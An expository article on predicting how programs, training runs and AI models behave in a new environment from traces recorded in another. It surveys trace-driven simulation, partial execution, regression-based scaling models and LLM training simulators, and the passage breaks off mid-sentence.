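# Predicting how a system behaves in a new environment from traces recorded in another

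## What a trace records and what has to be predicted

A trace is a time-ordered record of the events in one run of a system, such as a program's computations, the messages between processors, an AI agent's tool calls, or the turns of a conversation. Computer engineers have long used traces to predict how a program would run on a machine it had never run on. AI developers now use recorded conversations and agent runs in much the same way, to predict how a model will behave once people start using it.

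*Speedy* (Mohr, Malony and Shanmugam, 1995) uses a trace recorded on a Sun 4 workstation to predict how long a matrix multiplication program would take on the CM-5, a large parallel computer. The program can divide the matrices among the processors in nine ways, some much slower than others, and a programmer would like to pick one before getting time on the CM-5. The program ran on the Sun 4 with one thread for each processor of the target machine, all taking turns on the workstation's single processor. The trace recorded every point at which a thread asked for data that another thread held or waited for the others to catch up, along with the computing time in between. A tool called ExtraP then used the trace to predict running times on the CM-5.

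Here the Sun 4 is the source environment, the setting the trace or test result comes from. The CM-5 is the target environment, the setting the prediction is for, where the system has not yet been tested.

### What goes into the record

The contents of a trace depend on the question it is meant to help answer. Kaeli's *Issues in Trace-Driven Simulation* distinguishes address traces, which list the memory locations a program touched, instruction traces, which add the instructions themselves, and input/output traces, which list disk activity and transfers between devices. All of them leave things out, and recording can distort what they include. By Kaeli's figures, software that logs each memory reference slows a machine about tenfold, and interrupting it at every instruction slows it about a hundredfold. Timers still run at normal speed, so with a hundredfold slowdown, a timer that should fire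 after a million instructions fires after ten thousand. Tools that modify the program during compilation also tend to miss the operating system, which accounted for up to 70% of memory references in some IBM mainframe workloads.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of one attempt at a task by an AI agent (a model that calls tools over many steps). The record includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, but the outcome is separate. For example, an agent may finish by telling a customer that the flight is booked, and the transcript will contain that sentence even if the airline's database has no reservation.

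Many of these systems also make choices. A system's policy is the rule, algorithm or model that chooses its next action. In a data centre, the policy might be a short rule for deciding which job runs next, and in a chatbot it is the model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) write a policy as π(d | c), the probability of decision d given the inputs c. The policy in use during recording is called the logging policy, and the prediction is often about how the system would behave under a different policy.

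### From one environment to another

Mohr and colleagues gave the task a general form. Run the program in environment E1 and collect performance information, PI1. Combine PI1 with knowledge of how E1 and E2 resemble each other and how they differ, and obtain predicted performance information for E2, written PI2ᵖ. From that, compute whatever quantities matter, such as running time:

PI1 + knowledge of E1 and E2 → PI2ᵖ → PM2ᵖ

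Here PM stands for performance metrics and the raised p marks a prediction. If E2 exists and someone can get time on it, they measure the real PM2 and compare it with the prediction. Predicting a program's performance in a target environment from measurements made in another is called performance extrapolation.

Most of the difficulty lies in the "knowledge of E1 and E2". Bailey and Snavely's *Performance Modeling* divides this knowledge into an application signature, which summarises what the program demands of any machine, and a machine profile, which gives the rates at which a machine carries out basic operations. A raw address trace makes a poor signature because it can run to several gigabytes for a short program and depends on the machine. A good signature can be tiny. For example, one standard benchmark is more than 1,000 lines long but spends 99% of its time in a three-line loop,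 mostly fetching numbers from scattered places in memory. To predict the benchmark's speed on a new machine, one needs only the size of the problem and the rate at which the machine does scattered fetches from the level of memory where the problem fits.

For Mohr and colleagues, an environment consists of the compiler, the runtime system and the machine's architecture. That definition is enough for a matrix program, but an AI model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and its user. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) therefore write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C the context of use. They imagine one model in two clinical products. The first passes a doctor's question about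 a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The products behave differently with the same weights, so a test of M alone can't distinguish them.

A target environment can differ from the source in at least six respects, and a real move usually changes several at once.

| What differs | Example for a program | Example for an AI model |
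|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The new machine has faster processors and a slower network | The same weights run on a chip with less precise arithmetic |
| Scale | The trace comes from 8 processors and the job will use 1,024 | Tests lasted ten minutes and the real task lasts all day |
| Settings | A different compiler builds the program | A different system prompt or set of tools surrounds the model |
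| Mix of inputs | The trace covers small matrices and the customer has large ones | Tests used exam questions and users paste in half-finished code |
| Policy | A new rule decides which waiting job runs next | A new model replaces the one that wrote the recorded replies |
| People or systems that respond | Users submit more jobs because the machine is faster | A user rephrases a request after a refusal |

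When the hardware changes, the recorded sequence of events is often still usable with new timings. A policy change is harder to handle because, after the first choice that differs from the recorded one, the rest of the trace describes a run that might never have happened under the new policy. Using the trace anyway requires the exogenous trace assumption, which is that the change under study would not have altered the trace.

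In open-loop testing, the recorded inputs stay fixed whatever the system does. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, has an unreleased model write new replies to recorded conversations, leaving the conversation before each reply unchanged. In closed-loop testing, the system's actions change the inputs it receives next. Anthropic describes benchmarks of this kind for customer-service agents, in which a second model plays the customer and reacts to the agent. A closed-loop test can show one mistake leading to another, but somebody has to build the artificial customer, and it may not react as real customers do.

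Interpolation predicts for conditions between those already measured, and extrapolation predicts for conditions outside them. Given runs on 8 and 32 processors, a prediction for 16 is interpolation and a prediction for 128 is extrapolation. Interpolation is usually safer, but the matrix program shows that it can fail too. Mohr and colleagues found that cutting the matrices into blocks along both dimensions worked best when the number of processors was a perfect square, and that on 16 processors it beat the layout that was generally best. Neither 8 nor 32 is a perfect square, so a smooth curve drawn between those two runs would miss the change. With AI models, it is often unclear whether a prediction is interpolation or extrapolation, because there is no obvious scale, like the number of processors, on which a question about tax law falls between a question about medicine and a request for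 code.

### Why identical traces can precede different behaviour

Every prediction of this kind needs a claim about what stays the same, and the trace cannot supply it. Consider a program of two lines:

```
if processors > 16: split_work_evenly()
else:               split_work_by_rows()
```

A second version calls `use_one_processor()` in its first line instead. On a machine with 8 processors, both versions skip the first branch and run the second, so they leave the same trace, even if it includes every instruction. On a machine with 32 processors, the first version shares out the work and the second leaves 31 processors idle. More runs on the 8-processor machine, or more detailed logs, would not reveal this difference.

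Such a branch is realistic, because the best layout for the matrix program changes with the number of processors. Mohr and colleagues ran one thread on their workstation for each processor in the target machine. This makes a branch that depends on the number of threads go the way it would on the target, but it doesn't help with a branch that checks the physical hardware. A reader of a program's source code can find such a branch, but a neural network's weights contain no equivalent line.

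Santos-Grueiro (2026) states in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that two hypotheses about how an AI system behaves, θ and θ′, can be equivalent under a test regime E and still differ on interactions that E never includes. They are equivalent under E if they give the same probability to every dataset D that E could produce, so that P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D).

Even when a system has learned exactly how its environment works, records of its behavior there may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new one. Bellot and colleagues give a small example. An AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure indicator reads 0 or 1, and it has learned exactly what each treatment does in the patients seen so far. Two different internal models of the disease fit those observations perfectly. Under both, treatment 1 works in 60% of patients and treatment 0 in 40%, so the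 system picks treatment 1. Then it moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes the indicator at 1. For these patients, the first model predicts success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, while the second predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An observer who has only the records from the first group can't tell which model the system uses, and so can't know which treatment it will choose.

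In the same framework, an observer who knows what the change is can still sometimes rule out certain decisions, especially if the new condition was already common in the recorded data. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range further. But if the system learns that some part of its world has changed and nobody specifies how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. All of this assumes a system that maximises expected utility according to a model of the world. Real AI systems do this at best approximately, which widens the range of possible behaviour.

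*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that production-grade models for images, medical scans, language and health records diverge like this without anyone arranging it. Changing an arbitrary training choice, such as the random seed, left scores on ordinary held-out data about the same, but the resulting models differed on tests designed to resemble conditions of use. A training process is underspecified, in the paper's terms, when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

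Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on text about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Final training losses fell within a 5% band. Each network then learned to find the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities, from examples in which all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. The median network scored 0.89 on new questions of that type, but peak accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Choosing the network with the lowest loss would have helped little, since the 27 lowest-loss networks included only 2 of the 15 that did best on mixed questions. These are toy networks on an artificial task, and similar scores are a weaker condition than identical traces, though scores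 are what developers usually have when they compare models.

So the claim about what stays the same has to come from source code, knowledge of the machine, or runs in more than one environment. In *Performance Prediction by Trace Transformation*, Mendes made assessing a parallel program's stability part of the extrapolation. Sometimes a prediction fails because of an assumption nobody thought to write down. Bailey and Snavely predicted the running times of several large scientific programs on US Defense Department computers before department staff measured them. For one chemistry program, they had modelled the version that used a particular communication library, but in several cases the staff ran a version that used another. The average error for that program was 45.1%, partly because of this mismatch.

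### Three standards for a prediction

A prediction can succeed by ranking the options correctly, by getting the direction of a change right, or by giving the right absolute value. The predictions for the matrix program did well on ranking. Mohr and colleagues report that the predicted and measured times gave the same best layout at every processor count except 32, where the layout predicted to be best ran within 3% of the fastest. The predicted curves also rose and fell in roughly the same places as the measured ones. The predicted times were off by amounts that Mohr and colleagues call not excessive, and they argue that shape and relative position matter more. That is reasonable for a programmer choosing a layout, but someone who needs to know whether a job will finish overnight needs accurate absolute times.

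An AI developer can likewise ask which of three candidate models gives dangerous advice least often, whether the new model does so more often than the old one, or whether the rate is one reply in a thousand or one in a million. If two models have true rates of 20% and 30%, predictions of 2% and 3% rank them correctly but are too low by a factor of ten. Predictions can also be close to the true values and still give the wrong ranking. If two programs take 100 and 105 seconds, predictions that are off by 10% in opposite directions could be 110 and 94.5 seconds, which reverses the order. Kaeli warns that errors as small as 5% can invalidate a modelling result.

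The reliability of a ranking therefore depends partly on whether the predictions share their errors. The nine layouts all ran on one simulated CM-5, so a mistake about the speed of its processors would shift all nine predictions in the same direction and could leave the ranking intact. Errors are less likely to be shared when the options are different machines. Bailey and Snavely's blind predictions had an average absolute error of 20.5%, but it ranged from 12.9% on one type of machine to 41.0% on another, so a buyer comparing those two could easily have got the order wrong.

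## Replaying a recorded run on a model of another machine

ExtraP, the tool that made the matrix multiplication predictions, uses trace-driven simulation, which means simulating one part of a system and using a recorded trace for the rest. ExtraP takes the program's own computing from the trace and simulates the messages and the waiting, because those depend on the target machine.

### How ExtraP builds a prediction

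ExtraP works on programs written in pC++, a parallel extension of C++. The programmer spreads a collection of objects over the processors, and each processor works on its own share. A thread makes a remote access to use an object that another thread holds. At the end of each phase, the threads wait at a barrier until all of them have arrived.

While the threads take turns on the workstation, the runtime software treats remote accesses as instantaneous and releases the threads from a barrier as soon as the last one enters. The trace therefore holds the order of events and the computing time between them, but no communication delays, since those would reflect the workstation rather than the target.

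Suppose four threads compute for 8, 10, 9 and 13 milliseconds between two barriers. On the workstation they run one after another: thread 1 from 0 to 8 ms, thread 2 from 8 to 18, thread 3 from 18 to 27 and thread 4 from 27 to 40. ExtraP sorts the events by thread and shifts each thread's timestamps so that all four start at zero, as they would on four processors.

Moving the timestamps is valid only because each thread runs without interruption from one barrier to the next. Mohr and colleagues ensure this with a non-preemptive threads package, which switches threads only at synchronisation points. In pC++ the only such points are barriers that all threads share. An ordinary operating system may interrupt a thread at any moment to run another, so the gap between two events of thread 2 could include some of thread 3's work, which ExtraP would count as thread 2's. A program with locks would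 lack the regularity that shared barriers provide, because the order in which threads obtain a lock can change with their speed.

ExtraP then scales the computing times by the ratio of the two processors' speeds and adds the communication time. Suppose the target processor is twice as fast, the threads make 5, 20, 5 and 2 remote reads, and each read takes 0.2 ms.

| Time in ms | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 3 | Thread 4 |
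|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on the source machine | 8 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| Computing on the target | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Remote reads | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Arrival at the barrier | 5 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

If the barrier takes 1 ms, the phase takes 10 ms. Thread 4 has the most computing to do, but thread 2 now finishes last, so speeding up thread 4 would not shorten the phase. If each read took less than about 0.083 ms, thread 4 would finish last again. If each read actually took 0.3 ms, the phase would last 12 ms and the prediction would be 17% too low.

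In the real tool, a chain of modelled steps replaces the fixed 0.2 ms. A request goes through the runtime software and network interface on one side, crosses the network, and joins a queue at the thread that owns the data, which then sends a reply. The user sets the latency and bandwidth to match the target, and chooses when the owning thread checks its queue. The thread can interrupt its computation as soon as a request arrives, check at intervals, or handle requests only while it is itself waiting. Under the last rule, a request that arrives just as the owning thread begins 3 ms of computing takes more than 3 ms, however fast the network is. For barriers, the default model has every thread report to thread 0 and wait for a release message, which gives an upper bound on the delay. Users can substitute a faster scheme if the target has one.

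The nine layouts in the CM-5 check came from treating each matrix dimension in one of three ways: cutting it into blocks, dealing it out to the processors in turn, or leaving it whole. The predictions ranked these layouts well, but Mohr and colleagues give no average error for the absolute times, so there is no figure to compare with those of later tools. The test program, matrix multiplication, is also among the most regular parallel programs.

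The other test program solves Poisson's equation, a standard problem in physics, in two parts. ExtraP predicted that the part made of sine transforms would run 28.69 times faster on 32 processors than on one, but that the other part, called cyclic reduction, would gain little beyond 16 processors. The trace showed that this was because the transforms make no remote accesses, whereas cyclic reduction makes more as the number of processors grows. A programmer would therefore work on cyclic reduction first, even if the predicted speedups were off by a fair amount.

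### Measuring more on the target

A single speed ratio is accurate only if all code speeds up equally. If a new processor computes twice as fast but memory is no faster, a loop that mostly fetches data will gain far less than a loop that mostly multiplies. Processors that execute several instructions at once, and cores that share a cache, make the ratio even less reliable. *PHANTOM* (Zhai, Chen and Zheng, 2010) replaced the ratio with a measurement on one real node of the target machine.

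PHANTOM starts with a full run of the program on an existing machine, while logging software saves the contents of every message that each process receives. Unlike ExtraP, PHANTOM uses these contents, because it runs a process again. It starts a single process on the target node, and the replay software supplies the logged message at each receive call. The process therefore does its real work at the target node's speed without the other processes. Clock readings at each communication call give the computing time between calls. A network simulator combines these times with the latency, bandwidth and layout of the target's network.

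Zhai and colleagues usually replay as many processes at once as the node has cores, so that the processes compete for cache and memory as they would in a normal run. Replaying thousands of processes would take a long time, so they group processes that compute in similar ways and replay a representative of each group. For Sweep3D, a particle transport benchmark, the prediction error was below 5% on 1,024 cores.

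In PHANTOM, a branch that checks the processor type would go the right way because the code executes on the target's own hardware, whereas ExtraP would repeat the branch taken on the workstation. But if the new branch sent different messages, PHANTOM's log would not contain them. The log must also come from a full-scale run on an existing machine, so the method suits a move between machines of similar size. It can't predict a run on a machine larger than any that exists, which requires extrapolating from smaller runs, for example by fitting curves across processor counts.

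When the whole target machine is available for a few minutes, there is a simpler approach. Yang, Ma and Mueller, in *Predicting Parallel Applications’ Performance Across Platforms Using Partial Execution*, use no model of the machine or the program. Most scientific simulations repeat the same timestep thousands of times, so they run a few timesteps on both machines and compare:

predicted time = S₂ + (t₂ / t₁) × (T₁ − S₁)

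Here t₁ and t₂ are the average times per step on the reference machine and the target, S₁ and S₂ are the startup times, and T₁ is the known time of a full run on the reference machine. If steps take 2 seconds on the reference machine and 1.2 on the target, a 10-hour run with negligible startup should take 6 hours.

Yang and colleagues tried this with four simulation codes on ten parallel computers. In most cases, running 1% or less of the program was enough to predict the total time with at least 97% accuracy. For Sphot, which simulates the movement of photons, the error stayed within 1.5% on three target machines. On the slowest of the three, the full run took more than 11 hours and the partial run took 6 minutes.

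The short run may miss occasional events, such as saving results to disk. Suppose each computing step takes 1 second on the reference machine and half a second on the target, and after every tenth step both machines spend 5 seconds writing to disk. Ten steps then take 15 seconds on the reference machine and 10 on the target, a ratio of 0.67. The first nine steps alone give a ratio of 0.5, so a prediction based on them is 25% too low. Yang and colleagues therefore look for recurring spikes in the step times and average over a window as long as the interval between them. This works only if the partial run is long enough to include some spikes.

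| Method | What it takes from the source machine | What it takes from the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraP | Trace of all threads taking turns on one processor | Speed ratio, message and barrier parameters | Best layout, or within 3% of it |
| PHANTOM | Contents of all messages in a full run | Time on one node, network parameters | Error below 5% for Sweep3D on 1,024 cores |
| Partial execution | Total time of a full run, and a short run | A short run | Error of 3% or less in most cases |

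The results aren't directly comparable because the programs and machines differ. But a method that measures more on the target needs fewer assumptions about how the two machines are related. Partial execution accounts for the target's processor, network and disks without modeling any of them, as long as the rest of the run resembles the beginning.

### From parallel programs to training runs

Training a large language model suits these methods because it also repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates how each weight should change and updates it. Developers divide this work among GPUs in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a copy of the model and part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers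 on different GPUs.

Finding a good combination by trial is expensive. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the official training of the model DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

GPUs can exchange data and compute at the same time, so a list of events with durations isn't enough to predict how long a step takes. Suppose a GPU computes for 10 ms and then starts an exchange that takes 6 ms. Meanwhile it does another 8 ms of computing that doesn't need the exchanged data. A final update of 2 ms needs everything before it. The durations add up to 26 ms, but the step takes only 20 ms because the exchange finishes while the GPU is still computing. If a slower network stretches the exchange to 12 ms, the step takes 24 ms, so 6 ms of extra communication adds 4 ms to the step.

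An execution graph contains the information needed for this calculation. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) describes it as a set of nodes for computing and communication operations, joined by edges that show which operations depend on which. A simulator can start each operation as soon as the ones it depends on have finished.

*Chakra* (Sridharan, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard format for these traces, which MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has since adopted. *MLCommons Chakra* lists the format's contents as compute, memory and communication operations, the dependencies among them, their timing, and resource constraints. An example in a conference poster also titled *Chakra* (Heo, Sridharan and colleagues) includes a node for loading 4 MiB from memory. A compute node records the time taken, the number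 of arithmetic operations and the dimensions of the data. A communication node gives the type of exchange, the group of GPUs taking part, the message size and the time.

A trace that records both the time and the size of each operation can be used to simulate configurations with the same chips or different ones. If the chips are the same, the simulator can reuse the recorded times. If they are different, it can estimate new times from the sizes, but this requires a good model of the new chip.

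*Lumos*, by Liang, Kassa and colleagues, uses execution graphs to predict training speed from traces. The tool collects traces with Kineto, part of the widely used training software PyTorch, which *MoFa* (2025) notes takes only a few lines of extra code. It then reconstructs the graph and simulates it. On a production cluster with up to 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the simulated times for variants of GPT-3 differed from the measured ones by 3.3% on average. These simulations reproduced recorded runs, so the source and target environments were the same. The result shows that the graph captures the dependencies well, which is necessary for predicting a new configuration but doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

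Lumos makes such a prediction by altering the graph. Some changes leave most of the recorded times usable. If the number of model copies doubles and each copy still processes the same amount of text, every GPU does the same computation as before, and only the exchanges between copies need new times. To go from four pipeline stages to eight, Lumos assigns the recorded layers to new GPUs and adds a transfer at each new boundary. Splitting each layer more finely is harder, because the trace has no times for the smaller pieces, and an operation on a matrix half the size doesn't necessarily take half as long.

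*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) divides the work as ExtraP does. It converts traces of real runs into Chakra graphs, keeps the measured time of each computation, and simulates the communication on a different network. For Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with Nvidia A100 GPUs, it estimates that doubling the bandwidth between nodes would shorten a training step by up to 28.7% for jobs that communicate heavily. For two larger jobs, on 128 and 256 GPUs, the estimated savings from network upgrades are only 3.9% and 3.4%, because computation takes up most of each step.

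Nobody can check these numbers without the upgraded network. Ding and colleagues copy the idle periods from the trace into the graph unchanged, so if a GPU was idle because of something the upgrade would fix, the prediction will include a delay that wouldn't occur.

They also found that good settings for one training program can be poor for another. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 GPUs, the best step time they found was 1.50 seconds with TorchTitan and 0.44 seconds with Megatron-LM. When they used TorchTitan's best settings in Megatron-LM, a step took 1.3 seconds, about three times as long as with Megatron-LM's own. A trace from one program would therefore be a poor basis for choosing settings for the other, even on the same GPUs.

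Other tools run more of the real software. *Phantora* executes unmodified training programs in containers that each stand in for a server, and simulates only the GPU operations and the communication. The training program itself issues the operations for the new configuration, so nobody has to edit a graph. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), which is closer to PHANTOM, describes a system that replays execution graphs on a small number of real GPUs to emulate a much larger training run.

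### Testing two simulators on the same measurements

Developers of these tools usually report small errors. The simulator *Charon*, for example, reportedly has an error below 5.35% overall and below 3.74% for training on a large cluster. Dong and colleagues argue that such figures are hard to compare because every team uses its own hardware, software and models. They measured 348 configurations on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, covering 23 combinations of model and text length, so that others could test simulators against the same data.

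One study ran its own comparison of two simulators, Calculon and vTrain. Calculon computes times from formulas, while vTrain combines an execution graph with measured times for individual operations. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the average error was 8.88% for Calculon and 1.86% for vTrain. Both correctly identified the fastest configuration and the top three.

This is thin evidence for a general ranking of the two simulators. The comparison covers six configurations of one small model, because both simulators produced valid predictions for only six of the ten test configurations. vTrain also had measurements from ten other configurations of the same model on the same hardware. In a separate test, its error was 11.77% with measurements from only six configurations, chosen from the extremes of tensor parallelism, and 2.08% with ten that varied all three kinds of parallelism. Both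 the number and the variety of measurements may have contributed to the improvement.

Calculon did worse when Dong and colleagues tested it more widely. It wrongly rejected 7 of 20 workable configurations of the same model for needing too much memory, and its average error on the remaining 13 was about 16%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it predicted 73.76 seconds per step, but the measured time was 112.22 seconds. The version they used couldn't represent that model's attention mechanism and substituted an older one, so part of the 34% error comes from simulating a different model.

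### Predicting a step from separately timed operations

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM*, do without a trace of a full training run. They time each type of operation on its own at many sizes, and fit a regression model that predicts its time from its size. A formula then puts the step together:

step time = (m − 1 + s) × (F + B) + G + U

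The software cuts the batch into m pieces and sends them through s pipeline stages. F and B are the longest times any stage takes for the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and the backward pass, which computes the changes to the weights. G is the time the first stage takes to combine its results with those of the other copies, and U is the longest time any stage takes to update its weights. The s − 1 extra rounds are needed because the later stages are idle until the first piece reaches them. With 16 pieces, 4 stages and 0.3 seconds for F + B, the pipeline takes 19 × 0.3 = 5.7 seconds, compared with 4.8 if all stages could start at once.

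Regression can predict a time for a configuration that nobody has run, whereas replay has to start from a real run and becomes less certain with each change to it. But a trace records how operations overlapped, which the formula has to assume. An operation timed on an otherwise idle GPU may also take longer when it shares the GPU with other operations.

Zhang and colleagues tested five combinations of model and parallelism on each of two supercomputers, using up to 128 GPUs and models with up to 20 billion parameters. The average error was 4.98% on Perlmutter and 9.38% on Vista, which has newer GH200 processors. These errors are relative to the fastest step in each run. This hardly matters on Perlmutter, where the average step took less than 1% longer than the fastest, but on Vista the average step took between 5% and 108% longer.

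In the worst case, a 20-billion-parameter model on Vista, the fastest step took 6.39 seconds and the average step took 13.30. The prediction was about 5.85 seconds, 8.41% below the fastest step and 56% below the average. All five predictions for Vista were too low even for the fastest step, though Zhang and colleagues call them conservative. Anyone who reserved computer time based on them would run out before the job finished.

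Ranking configurations by their best step can give a different order from ranking them by their average step. Zhang and colleagues ran the 20-billion-parameter model on Vista with eight pipeline stages and layers split four ways, and again with four stages and layers split eight ways. Both versions process the same amount of text per step. The eight-stage version had the faster best step, at 6.39 seconds against 7.48, and was also predicted to be faster. But its average step was slower, at 13.30 seconds against 12.75, and the average determines when training will finish.

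### Why communication is harder to predict than computing

A GPU takes about the same time whenever it multiplies two matrices of a given size, but the time it takes to exchange data depends on the other GPUs and on whatever else is using the network. A GPU that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one in its group, so a delay anywhere can spread. Zhang and colleagues attribute Vista's irregular step times to its having one GPU per node, which means all communication between GPUs uses the shared network. Perlmutter has four GPUs per node, and they can combine some of their results before sending anything over the network.

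In Zhang and colleagues' predictions for Vista, the errors for some types of exchange were around 50%. These errors had little effect on the predicted totals because those exchanges took less than 5% of each step. Exchanges within split layers take much more of the time on Vista, and their errors never exceeded 8%. Zhang and colleagues think these errors were smaller because such exchanges happen so often that random delays average out.

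Predicting how much of the communication overlaps with computing is also difficult. Dong and colleagues checked vTrain's estimates of the communication time that doesn't overlap with computing, and found an average error of 136%. They divide the difference between the predicted and measured times by the average of the two, so a single prediction with an error of 136% is off by a factor of about five. vTrain had treated exchanges as happening one after another when many overlapped with computing. The error in this component averaged 8.7 seconds, while the error for the whole step averaged only 0.2 seconds. Either other errors cancelled it out or the total barely depended on it, and a user who relied on vTrain to decide whether to buy a faster network could be badly misled.

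Dong and colleagues also ran two small models in the same configurations on eight Ascend accelerators and on eight older Nvidia V100 GPUs. The order of matrix multiplications from slowest to fastest was almost the same on both systems, with rank correlations above 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. For complete training steps, the correlations were only 0.72 and 0.66. Communication that didn't overlap with computation took 17% and 11% of the time on the GPUs, but 28.5% and 30% on the Ascend system. The Ascend ranking was still useful for making a shortlist, because its three fastest configurations included the fastest one on the GPUs for both models. Taking only the top one would have reduced speed by 6.9% for one of the models.

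All of these tools predict the time for a normal step. A training run that lasts for weeks also loses time to hardware failures and to restarting from saved copies of the model. *MoFa* points out that earlier methods don't account for this lost time. A trace of a few steps without failures doesn't show how often failures will happen.

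## Extending small runs to larger scales and other settings

PHANTOM needs a log from a run as large as the one it predicts, and large runs are hard to get. Barnes, Rountree and colleagues waited nearly a month to get 256 nodes for one of their programs. In *A Regression-Based Approach to Scalability Prediction* (2008), they asked to what extent many small runs could replace a large one.

How run time changes with more processors depends partly on whether the problem grows too. Under strong scaling, the problem stays the same size, so doubling the number of processors at best halves the run time. Under weak scaling, the problem grows in proportion to the number of processors, so at best the run time stays constant.

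### Fitting a curve to run times

Barnes and colleagues fit the logarithm of the run time T:

log₂ T = β₁ log₂ x₁ + … + βₙ log₂ xₙ + g(q)

The x's are inputs such as the dimensions of the problem, and q is the number of processors. The function g is either linear or quadratic in log₂ q. If it is linear, every doubling of q multiplies the time by the same factor, say 0.55. A quadratic allows that factor to change as q grows, so each doubling can help less than the last and eventually slow the program down. For programs that communicate a lot, they fit computing time and communication time separately, since the two often change at different rates.

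Their headline result is a median error between 6.2% and 17.3% at up to 1,024 processors, from runs on as few as 128. This range covers six programs, although the lowest figure for those six in the results table is 6.7%. It excludes a seventh program that hardly communicates and is trivial to predict. The range reports the best result for each program, and most of these results needed training runs on far more than 128 processors.

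| Program | Median error from runs on about an eighth of the target | Best median error | Largest training runs in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 13.0% | 6.7% | 484 processors |
| CG | 66.3% | 12.2% | 256 |
| LU | 15.8% | 13.8% | 512 |
| SP | 7.7% | 7.7% | 100 |
| SMG | 25.6% | 6.7% | 128 |
| Sweep3D | 33.2% | 17.3% | 512 |

The target was 1,024 processors for every program except SMG, where it was 256. CG's 66.3% comes from fitting computing and communication separately. Fitting the total time gave 120%.

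Predictions for CG also got worse when the training data included runs on 512 processors. For some inputs, each processor's share of the data was small enough at 512 processors to fit in its cache, so going from 256 to 512 cut cache misses by a factor of up to six instead of the expected two. The regression extrapolated this drop and predicted a similar one from 512 to 1,024, which didn't occur.

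For Sweep3D, Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose an awkward layout, with the processors in a single line along one side of the grid. The sides were 300 to 500 cells long, and any processors beyond that length had no work. Runs on 128 or 256 processors therefore used every processor, while a run on 1,024 left more than half of them idle.

They suggest a check that needs no large runs, which is to predict the larger training runs from the smaller ones. Using runs on up to 16 processors to predict the time on 128 worked badly for CG and well for LU, the same pattern as at 1,024. They acknowledge that this covers only two programs. The check would also have missed the problem with Sweep3D, because all the processors had work in the 128-processor runs.

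Fitting logarithms is also risky, because an error of 1 in log₂ T is a factor of two in T. *Prediction of High-Performance Computing Input/Output Variability and Its Application to Optimization* (2020) tested several statistical models on 585 cases outside the measured range. Models of the logarithm produced errors too large to make sense, so the study returned to the original scale for extrapolation.

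### Extra-P and its general form

Extra-P, which is a different tool from the ExtraP that replays traces, fits a separate curve for each function in a program. Calotoiu, Hoefler and colleagues, in *Using Automated Performance Modeling to Find Scalability Bugs in Complex Codes*, start from the observation that the cost of most algorithms is a sum of a few powers and logarithms:

f(p) = Σₖ cₖ · p^(iₖ) · log₂^(jₖ)(p)

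Here p is the number of processes and each cₖ is a coefficient to fit. By default, i can be 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2, 2½ or 3, and j can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 21 possible terms, from a constant up to p³ log² p. There are no negative powers because the method is mainly for weak scaling, where run time is not expected to fall as 1/p.

The software first tries every one-term formula. It fits each formula's coefficient on part of the data, checks the result on the rest, and keeps the formula that does best. Then it allows two terms, then three, and stops when another term no longer improves a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. Limiting the choice of terms protects against overfitting, since a flexible enough curve can pass through every measurement and still be far off beyond the measured range.

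Under weak scaling, the small runs also take little compute. If every run takes an hour regardless of size, runs on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 processors use 2,047 processor-hours in total, which is less than a single run on 2,048 processors uses.

Calotoiu and colleagues also tested Sweep3D. They trained on six runs with 64 to 2,048 processes and predicted a run with 262,144, which is 128 times the largest. Their prediction was off by 6.2% for the time spent waiting to receive messages, which took the most time at that scale. It was off by 0.01% for computing time and by 23% for a global sum across all processes. The fitted waiting time grows with the square root of the number of processes. That makes sense because Sweep3D's work moves diagonally across a square grid of processes, and quadrupling the number of processes doubles the length of the diagonal.

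Barnes and colleagues extrapolated Sweep3D by a factor of eight with a median error of 33.2%, while Calotoiu and colleagues extrapolated sixteen times further and predicted the main contributors to run time much more accurately. The studies used different machines and types of scaling, so their results aren't a fair comparison of the two methods. But the square layout behaves the same way at every size, unlike the single line of processors. The size of the extrapolation seems to matter less than whether new behavior appears between the measured and predicted scales.

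Calotoiu and colleagues use Extra-P mainly to find the functions that will become bottlenecks, so they care more about ranking functions than about predicting accurate times. Extra-P ranked the five most time-consuming functions in Sweep3D in the same order whether the training runs stopped at 2,048 processes or 8,192.

### A term too small to see

Suppose the true run time of a program in seconds is

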